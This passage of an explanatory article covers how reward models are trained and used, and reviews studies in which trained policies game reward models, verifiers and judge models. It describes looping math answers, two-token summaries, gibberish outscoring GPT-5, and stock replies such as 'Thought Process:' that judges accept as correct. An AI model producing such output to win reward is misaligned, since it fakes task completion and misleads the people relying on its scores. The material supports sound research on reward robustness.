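# Reward models that score degenerate and off-task responses highly

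## What a reward model is and what its score is meant to measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, so that the response people would prefer should get the higher reward. They use the rewards to choose among a language model's responses, filter training data, or train the language model itself. Sometimes the rewards are badly wrong. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models, on 100 prompts. GPT-5's answers averaged a reward of +17.48. Strings of repeated fragments and stray tokens from several languages averaged +33.64, and 97.6% of them outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

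Not all nonsense scores highly; randomly drawn tokens averaged −3.42. Zhang and colleagues found the high-scoring strings by training a second language model to raise the reward, so the result is weak evidence about how the reward model treats ordinary text. But the result is harder to dismiss because training language models to raise the reward is one of the main uses of reward models.

### From a language model to a single number

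A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove that output layer and put in a linear layer with a single output:

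$$r_\theta(x, y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses reward models of this form to score summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does the same for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The last token is the natural place to read the score, because a model that processes text from left to right hasn't processed the whole response until then. Reading the score there also means that the response gets a single number, which doesn't show which sentences contributed to it.

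A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. For InstructGPT, 40 contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each ranking of four to nine outputs is split into pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

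In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared the responses in most pairs and rated one as better than the other, from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. They could also mark that neither response was valid, and the researchers discarded those annotations. The researchers also dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too widely or had no clear overall preference. Agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw labels to 0.878 after the filtering. The remaining 7,118 pairs lean toward clear-cut choices in which at least one response passed as an answer.

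The reward is therefore a prediction of which response such labellers would pick. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of "human values". Truth and usefulness affect the reward only to the extent that the labellers noticed and cared about them.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

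To turn comparisons into a training signal, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each response a strength and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

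The left side is the probability that a person shown prompt $x$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 1/1.22 \approx 0.82$. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 82% of the time.

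Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. In the worked pair, if people did choose the response with reward 2.0, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20. If they chose the other one, it is $-\log 0.18$, about 1.70. The slope of the loss differs in the same direction (0.18 against 0.82), so training pushes hardest on pairs that the model has in the wrong order and barely moves pairs that it already has well apart.

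The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so the loss alone does not determine what a reward of 2.0 means. The loss also has no term for responses unlike any in $D$.

Regression is another way to train the same network, which learns to predict the helpfulness rating that annotators gave to a single response. The choice between regression and Bradley–Terry training seems to matter little, at least on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Wang and colleagues found that regression scored 93.0 on this test and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Starting Bradley–Terry training from the regression model, with some further tuning, raised the score to 94.1.

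### What developers do with the number

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model does not change.

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They sample many responses to each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the language model on them. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his textbook that 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt is typical. Developers can keep the best response to each prompt, which leaves every prompt in the data, or the best responses overall, which can tilt the data toward easy prompts because a hard prompt may have no response that scores high enough.

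Reinforcement learning uses the number most directly. The language model under training, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward the responses that scored well. In the standard form, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, set out, the policy $\pi_\phi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

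where $P$ is the distribution of prompts, $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage of training. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log[\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ over the responses that the trained policy produces, and $\beta$ sets its price. A response that training has made a thousand times likelier contributes $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it costs about 0.7 points of reward.

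Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the reward is not trustworthy for responses that are very different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero when they searched for their gibberish, which removed the penalty from the objective.

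### Judge models and answer verifiers

Two other tools serve a similar purpose and are sometimes also called reward models. The first is a judge model, a language model that keeps its ordinary output layer. The developer prompts it with grading instructions, the question and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict, often after an explanation. It needs no preference training, although some developers train models specifically to judge. Judges can replace reward models, and researchers also use them to check reward models. For example, Bukharin and colleagues had Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, alongside human raters, decide whether responses with high rewards were worse than the alternatives.

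An answer verifier checks a response against something fixed. It compares the final number with the known solution to a maths problem, say, or runs a program against a set of tests. Its output is usually just pass or fail, and it needs a task with a checkable answer, so creative writing and open-ended advice still depend on a reward model or a judge. (An outcome reward model sits in between: it is a network trained on correct and incorrect solutions to predict whether an answer is right.)

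Verifiers also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where the policy writes a group of programs for each task and tests decide which ones earn a reward. In between 11.9% and 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was incorrect, so training reinforced only incorrect code in those groups. Still, a program has to run and return the expected outputs to pass, which rules out most of the degenerate and off-task text that reward models can score highly.

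### Degenerate and off-task responses

A degenerate response is text that has broken down as language or as content, such as a loop, a nearly empty output, or gibberish. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert lists the word "JavaScript" repeated over and over as one of the recurring signs of early chat models that developers had trained too hard against a reward model.

An off-task response is fluent but does not do what the prompt asked. For example, one of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A response that only rephrases this request is off-task, and so is one that promises five excellent ideas but ends before listing them. A list of five bad ideas is a poor answer, though people can reasonably disagree about how poor, but it is not off-task or degenerate.

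Some responses are only partly broken. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high rewards to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle, both of which may still contain an answer.

### Two errors, and why one is worse under training

A reward model can score a bad response too high or a useful one too low. If it gives response A a higher reward than response B but people prefer B, the order is wrong. Because only differences in reward matter, the pair alone does not show whether A's reward is too high or B's is too low. Distinguishing the two errors requires more responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues use a test of this kind in part of their work. They count a response as a failure only if its reward is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt and its quality, as scored by a separate and stronger reward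 model, is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average.

The two errors have different consequences once somebody selects for high rewards. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works this out for best-of-n in a simplified setting, where each response is either good or bad and the reward model labels it one or the other. Let $p$ be the share of sampled responses that are good, $a$ the share of bad responses that the model labels good, and $m$ the share of good responses that it labels bad. By Bayes' rule, a response that the model labels good really is good with probability

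$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)a}$$

This value does not depend on the number of samples. With $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, it is $0.24/0.31$, or about 77%. If $p$ stays at 0.3 but $a$ is zero and the model misses 80% of the good responses, each sample has only a 6% chance of being good and labeled good. However, 50 samples contain at least one such response about 95% of the time, and every response the model labels good is good. Extra sampling can therefore make up for good responses the model misses, but it can't remove the limit on quality set by bad responses with high rewards.

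This holds only if the misses are independent. If a reward model gives low scores to an entire kind of useful answer, more samples will not help on prompts that need that kind.

With graded rewards the bad high scorers can do more damage than the ceiling suggests, because best-of-n looks for the single highest number and a string at +33 beats every honest answer at +17. *Chasing the Tail*, *Chasing the Tail* (2025)

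 reaches a matching conclusion for reinforcement learning: overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, comes mainly from inaccuracy among the highest-scoring responses. In its simulations, a reward model with errors in that region could look acceptable while the policy stayed near its starting point, and the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further away.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses which outputs gain probability during training and proves that some reward errors are harmless and a few even help. Inflating the reward for a bad response may have no effect if the starting policy almost never produces that response, because training will rarely reinforce it. Errors on common text can be harmful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses with apologies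 highly. Apologies are easy for a chat model to produce, and reinforcement learning drove the policy toward them until the training run collapsed.

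## Repetitive, near-empty and meaningless text that scores well

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported an early case of a reward model making a language model write worse. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains but labellers rated the summaries lower, and eventually summaries with higher rewards tended to be the ones labellers liked less.

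The overoptimised policy writes odd summaries. For one post, the human summary says that the writer is 28, male, lives in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of a post about a broken fridge describes a landlord who "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Stiennon and colleagues printed eight such summaries, and all eight contain "negatively effecting", "???", "dumbass" and "pls".

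These summaries are only partly degenerate. Stiennon and colleagues point out that they still convey the rough gist of each post, and a reader can tell which post is about the fridge and which is about gymnastics. The repetition is across summaries, not within any one of them, so a program that counted repeated phrases in a single summary would detect little of it.

The reward models' performance on ordinary text did not reveal the problem. On summaries of news articles, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project agreed with a labeller 64.8% of the time, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The reward model behind "postponees" was the same size.

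### Repeated phrases in long translations

Two experiments from 2022 produced text that was more plainly broken. In the first, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, 2022) trained a German-to-English translator by reinforcement learning, with BLEURT as the reward and a KL penalty. BLEURT is a network that rates a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, and its developers trained it on expert ratings from an annual machine-translation competition. The translator's average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, an apparent improvement.

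The problem appeared in long passages. For source texts of more than 180 tokens, Pang and colleagues measured the percentage of three-token sequences in each translation that were repeats. In human reference translations of these texts, it is about 12%. During the first 45,000 training steps, translations with more than 40% repeated sequences had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and those with less than 20% had an average of 42.3. The highly repetitive translations did not score lower, even though BLEURT compares each translation with a correct one.

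One sample, at 39.7%, starts as a garbled but recognisable list of fictional foster children and orphans that includes Superman, Lyra Belacqua and Jane Eyre. It then repeats "and then, you know," until it ends. During training, the average BLEURT score on long passages and the amount of repetition both increased. Stronger KL penalties did not eliminate the repetition.

The difference between 42.7 and 42.3 is too small to show that BLEURT favours repetition. The comparison also pools samples from a long stretch of training. If later translations looped more but were better in other respects, BLEURT could penalise looping slightly without the averages showing it. Both figures are far below the test-set average, so the looping translations did not score well, though they scored about as well as cleaner translations of passages of similar length.

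That is enough to cause trouble in training. If the reward model doesn't penalize repetition, any other pressure toward it will determine whether the policy repeats itself. Pang and colleagues note that generators trained in the ordinary way, by imitating example text, often put high probability on repetitive output. The KL penalty holds the policy close to such a generator, so it guards only weakly against this failure.

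BLEURT's training data also contained very little text of this sort. Of the 247,157 rated translations, 58 had more than 40% repeated sequences, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens.

### Summaries of two tokens or fewer

Pang and colleagues' other experiment used AgreeSum, a task that requires writing a summary faithful to every article in a cluster of news articles. The reward came from a classifier trained on human annotations to judge whether a summary is faithful to an article. It was right on 79% of held-out examples. Reinforcement learning against this classifier shrank the summaries until more than 90% were at most two tokens long.

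The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. Pang and colleagues therefore count this as a coverage gap. The annotators never said whether a two-token summary was acceptable, so the training data didn't determine how the classifier would score one.

The classifier may have judged faithfulness correctly, as Pang and colleagues partly concede when they say that an article can technically entail a near-empty summary. A two-token summary can hold little more than a name, and a summary that claims nothing can't claim anything false, so a perfect judge of faithfulness might well have approved it. On this reading, the error was using faithfulness as the whole reward when readers also want to learn something from a summary. More annotated short summaries would fix the problem only if annotators marked them as bad, which would require asking them about something other than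 faithfulness.

Pang and colleagues mention a similar, still older case. In 2017, researchers trained a dialogue agent to negotiate, and it drifted into incomprehensible sentences because the reward did not specify how to score them.

### Loops in mathematical reasoning

More recent evidence on repetition comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than the whole response. Developers use them mostly for mathematics, where solutions split naturally into steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on about 57,000 problems. In the relevant runs, the only reward came from the process reward model, with no separate reward for correct final answers, and the KL penalty was weak ($\beta = 0.001$).

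To track repetition they defined a repeat score. Take all the sequences of $n$ neighbouring tokens in a response and count how many are distinct:

$$\text{Repetition-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct sequences of length } n}{\text{all sequences of length } n}$$

The repeat score is the larger of Repetition-2 and Repetition-3. For example, a line of seven different tokens that occurs 50 times in a row contains 349 neighbouring pairs, only seven of them distinct, so it scores $1 - 7/349 \approx 0.98$. Ordinary prose also scores above zero because common word pairs recur, and the score tends to rise as a text gets longer, but it approaches 1 only if the text loops.

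Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared three process reward models: a standard one, a variant called PQM that learns to rank steps against each other, and their own design, CRM. With the standard model and PQM, the reward climbed quickly while responses grew very long, the repeat score neared its maximum, and accuracy on a benchmark of 500 competition problems fell. The run with CRM stayed stable.

One of the looping answers is to a problem that gives an arithmetic sequence with $a_4 + a_6 = 18$ and asks for the sum of the first nine terms. The policy correctly derives $a_1 + 4d = 9$, which makes the answer $9 \times 9 = 81$. It then writes $9 \cdot 99$, starts the solution again, and repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" until the phrase breaks down into a column of "Let" and "Let9". In another answer, to a counting problem about the residents of a town, the policy sets up the sets correctly,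 then switches to finding the maximum and minimum of an unrelated function and writes that instruction repeatedly.

The way the training adds up step rewards may explain part of this. For each token, the algorithm sums the rewards of everything from that point on and subtracts an average taken from the other sampled responses. The standard model's step rewards are positive. Suppose a useful step gets 0.6 and a looping line gets 0.2. Ten useful steps then total 6 points, and 200 looping lines after them add another 40. Looping lines increase the sum even if the reward for each is only slightly above zero.

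Another experiment in the same paper partly fits this account. Zhang, Shan and colleagues replaced the step rewards of the standard model and PQM with their logarithms. A step that had earned 0.6 now earned $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$, so every extra step lowered the total reward. The policies wrote less and less, and failed by producing near-empty responses instead of looping ones. But the paper reports that responses also collapsed in length with a version of CRM whose step rewards are never negative. Adding up positive rewards should have favored longer responses, so it can't be the whole explanation.

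These runs warrant caution because Zhang, Shan and colleagues reimplemented the baselines themselves, and a looping baseline makes their own method look good. Language models also loop when no reward model is involved. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), researchers have known since the early days of large language models that text can become repetitive when sampling has little randomness. Better training data made the problem less severe, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training examples are full of backtracking and rechecking.

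Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) say in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that open reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid degenerate repetition, and that the usual penalties on repeated tokens can still leave 4% or more of outputs looping. Zhang, Shan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 in training but tested at zero, so some looping in their tests would be unsurprising whatever reward they trained with.

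The comparison between reward models resolves most of this worry. All the runs started from the same policy and used the same problems, but only some of them looped, so the choice of reward model made a difference. The comparison does not show whether the standard model's rewards trained the policy to loop or only failed to suppress a tendency it already had. The same question is open for BLEURT.

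### Repetition under judge models

Judge models have also scored similar text highly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a policy to write the next turn of a conversation as a person would, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. The policy learned several tricks that raised its scores, including copying recent turns word for word. Better filtering and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, a more capable model that was too expensive to use as the judge in training. This suggests that the judge's weakness was at least part of the problem.

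The model being trained can also be a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained to write critiques of responses and rewarded for how closely they matched those of human annotators. At first the researchers measured the match by recall, the share of the human critiques that also appeared in the model's list. Writing more critiques can never lower recall, and the model wrote far too many.

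They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's critiques that match a human one). In long runs, the model began repeating the same critique. The process reward rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

Repetition could raise F1 if the comparison counts every copy separately. Suppose the humans made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes its one good point ten times, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, though the critique contains nothing new. To address this, the researchers instructed the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first.

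Training a model against a reward can reduce repetition as well as increase it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repetition in text from the language model Qwen3-4B, on a scale where lower is better. The untrained model scored 11.51. A common form of training against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, raised the score to 13.58, while the paper's proposed method lowered it to 7.52.

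The same paper reports stray non-language tokens in stories written by models trained directly on their own verification signal. One story is about a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for \_\_+#—lost heirlooms, missing cats". The text around the stray characters is fluent, and a reader would probably take them for a formatting error.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring junk strings with no fluent text around them. During the search, they scrambled the mapping between the tokens that the attacking language model wrote and the text that the reward model received. They ran two versions of this search against each of two reward models.

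| Text scored | Llama reward model: mean reward | Llama: share above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: mean reward | Qwen: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Search, version 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search, version 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama model is the top-ranked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen model is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Each search produced eight responses per prompt, so the 100% in the last row is 800 out of 800 responses.

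One prompt asks for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The winning response opens with fragments such as "surveys, and" and "Request Thanks", then continues with the Czech word "všechno" ("everything"), broken up by quotation marks, bits of Vietnamese and Cyrillic text, and a reserved vocabulary marker that never occurs in normal writing. It scored +36.50, while GPT-5's answer scored +28.75. Another prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response contains neither, and repeats programming terms like "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among bits of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's answer scored +30.63.

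The responses that the Qwen model wrongly scored highly look much the same, with "LoginPage" and scraps of German, Chinese and Turkish, but their lead over ordinary answers can be small. On the same request for a story, one of them scored +15.56 and GPT-5's answer scored +14.38.

The random tokens are the control. If the reward models gave high or erratic scores to anything unfamiliar, random strings should have scored well at least occasionally. With the Llama model, none of them beat the GPT-5 answer. With the Qwen model, 1% did, but this may not mean much, because that is only eight strings in 800, and a single prompt with a very low-scoring GPT-5 answer would produce that many.

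In the second version of the search, the scrambled text also scored low before any training. It averaged −18.15 with the Llama model, and only 1.125% of the responses beat GPT-5. So both reward models give most nonsense a low reward, and the high scores go to particular patterns that the search had to find.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the responses from the first version of the search at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions. The shortest had negative rewards on average. All those up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average, and adding the last 256 tokens raised the reward from about +7 to above +30. They conclude that the extreme reward depends on sequence length.

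However, truncating a response changes its ending as well as its length. The reward comes from the hidden state at the last token, so the search may have found endings that produce a high reward. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or a long response with a different ending, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of the ending.

### Text from ordinary training and text from a search

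The looping translations and mathematics answers, the two-token summaries and the copied dialogue turns all came from training runs meant to produce good text. The researchers started with a sensible policy and a reward that tracked quality reasonably well on familiar examples. These cases are therefore direct evidence that training can produce degenerate text even when nobody is trying to find it.

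Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on purpose to see what would happen, so their summaries are a slightly different case. But they were not looking for bad text, and weak penalties are fairly common. The mathematics runs used $\beta = 0.001$ as a normal setting.

Pang and colleagues say they set out to demonstrate that the problem exists, and they leave how often it occurs to later work. Their reward models were small and specialised, and the judge in the dialogue experiment was a small general-purpose model. None of the ordinary runs used a large general-purpose reward model of the kind developers train for chat assistants, so they don't establish that such a model would reward repetitive text.

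The gibberish result does concern highly ranked reward models of that kind. It shows that meaningless text can get a higher reward than a good answer, even from a model ranked first on a benchmark. It doesn't show how common such text is or that a chat model would ever write it. The search began with scrambled nonsense, whereas a chat model in ordinary training starts from fluent text and may never produce such a string for training to reinforce.

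The KL penalty could be a further barrier if it is strong enough. Suppose a high-scoring string contains 200 tokens that the starting policy would each have chosen with probability 1 in 100,000, and that the other tokens are predictable. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of about $200 \times \log 100{,}000 \approx 2{,}300$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 230 points, while the string's advantage over GPT-5's answers in the first search was only about 16, so writing it would lower the policy's net reward. At $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is 2.3 points, and writing the string would raise the net reward.

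## Responses that look like answers but do not answer

A KL penalty can keep a policy away from gibberish because the starting policy would almost never write it. The penalty gives much less protection against off-task responses, because chat models often open a good answer by repeating the question or promising to work step by step. A policy only has to stop after that opening to leave the question unanswered.

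### Announcing an answer and stopping

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-7B ended up producing responses that look like answers but do not answer the question. The training data was 30,000 questions with known answers. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the response and the reference answer, and output "yes" if the response's final answer matched the reference and "no" if it didn't. The reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

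During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The trained policy then replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of 5,000 new questions, and nearly all its other replies were sentences like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

The run had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. Suppose the starting policy would write only "Thought Process:" once in 100,000 responses. A policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of $\log 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$, which costs about 0.12 against a possible reward of 1. (This ignores a rescaling of rewards that the run also used.)

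To measure how widespread the problem was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems), AIME (olympiad-level problems), and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning (both general reasoning). None of the responses answers a question, so every yes from a judge is a false positive.

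| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Response and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
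| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM were trained specifically to check answers. The rest are general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current judges may differ.

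General-Verifier has a lower average false positive rate than GPT-4o, but it accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of the AIME problems. A policy in training can exploit a verifier with only one such response, so the verifier's highest false positive rate is a better guide to the risk than its average.

A model's agreement with people on ordinary responses is a poor guide to whether it will accept empty ones. On 500 answers written by a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with the human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 0.90, but it accepted the empty responses 14.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for Qwen.

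### Why a judge accepts an empty answer

The grading instructions told the general-purpose judges to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so their yes verdicts went against those instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are solving the question themselves and comparing their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. If so, a model that can solve the problem would approve any response, even a blank one.

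In one test, removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something other than the question must cause most of the false positives there.

Another of their experiments bears on this explanation. They let four judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. If judges approve an empty response because they have solved the problem themselves, they should do so more often on easy problems, and they did. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 95.5% of the empty responses on GSM8K and 38.1% on AIME. The rates were 87.6% and 4.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 77.9% and about 8% for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

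The explanation fits less well when the model does not write out its reasoning. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct accepted 82.0% of the empty responses on AIME when it had to reply immediately. A model of that size is unlikely to solve most olympiad-level problems, especially without working, so it may just be biased toward answering yes.

Having a judge write out its reasoning is an unreliable defence. It cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted non-answers on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt works better for mathematics, but for open-ended questions a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

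### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty openings. They started from the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples.

The 7B judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1%, with a maximum of 2.9%, while the 32B judge's averaged 0.8%, with a maximum of 5.4%. The added training data did not include the ten test responses. The 7B judge agreed with human verdicts about as well as Multi-sub RM did, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.91 respectively.

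Most of the improvement probably came from the ordinary training data. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7B model on the same 160,000 responses but without the added sentences, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained 7B model. The added sentences helped most in the worst cases, cutting the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Ten fixed responses are also an easier test than a policy in training, which can try many other responses. When Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of the ten, they quickly found more that worked on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems and "mental process" on 16.1%. They leave phrases that come at the end of reasoning, such as claims to have checked the answer, for later work.

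Zhao and colleagues cite some independent support for the basic finding. In the same year, Huang and colleagues also found that empty symbols and nonsense could deceive judges in mathematics, though they tested mainly small models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls the weakness particularly dangerous in reinforcement learning, but it relies on Zhao and colleagues' results and does not replicate them.

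These experiments all tested judges that return a verdict. A reward model that computes a score from the last token can't write out a solution before scoring, and the experiments don't show how it would score the response "Thought process:".

### Restating the prompt

There is less evidence on restated questions. The closest is the set of 20,000 first sentences that Zhao and colleagues used for retraining. One question gives the sums that 40 students donated to an earthquake appeal and asks for the mode, median and average. The sentence they kept says only that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. Another sentence says only that the insured amount is the place to start on an insurance problem.

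However, Zhao and colleagues labelled these sentences as wrong automatically and did not measure how often other judges accept them. The collapsed policy gave generic replies that could fit any question, rather than restating the question it was given. A policy has to learn more to restate questions, because the restatement changes with every prompt, and it gains nothing by doing so if "Thought Process:" already earns the reward.

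Restating what someone said may score higher in conversation, where there is no reference answer and repetition can seem attentive. The dialogue policy that copied recent turns word for word is one example. A more natural example is a counselling reply that only paraphrases the user's message.

### Work that is claimed or only looks finished

A response can also claim work that wasn't done, such as sending an email or checking the latest figures. People comparing two responses may not be able to tell that the work wasn't done, and if they prefer the response that claims more, a reward model will learn to score such claims highly.

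One way to find out what a reward model has learned is to turn it into written criteria. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, did this for reward models at OpenAI with a method they call ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. ARGO searches for a rubric that makes a judge model choose between responses as the reward model does. Formally, it looks for the rubric that minimises

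$$\mathbb{E}_{x, y_1, y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

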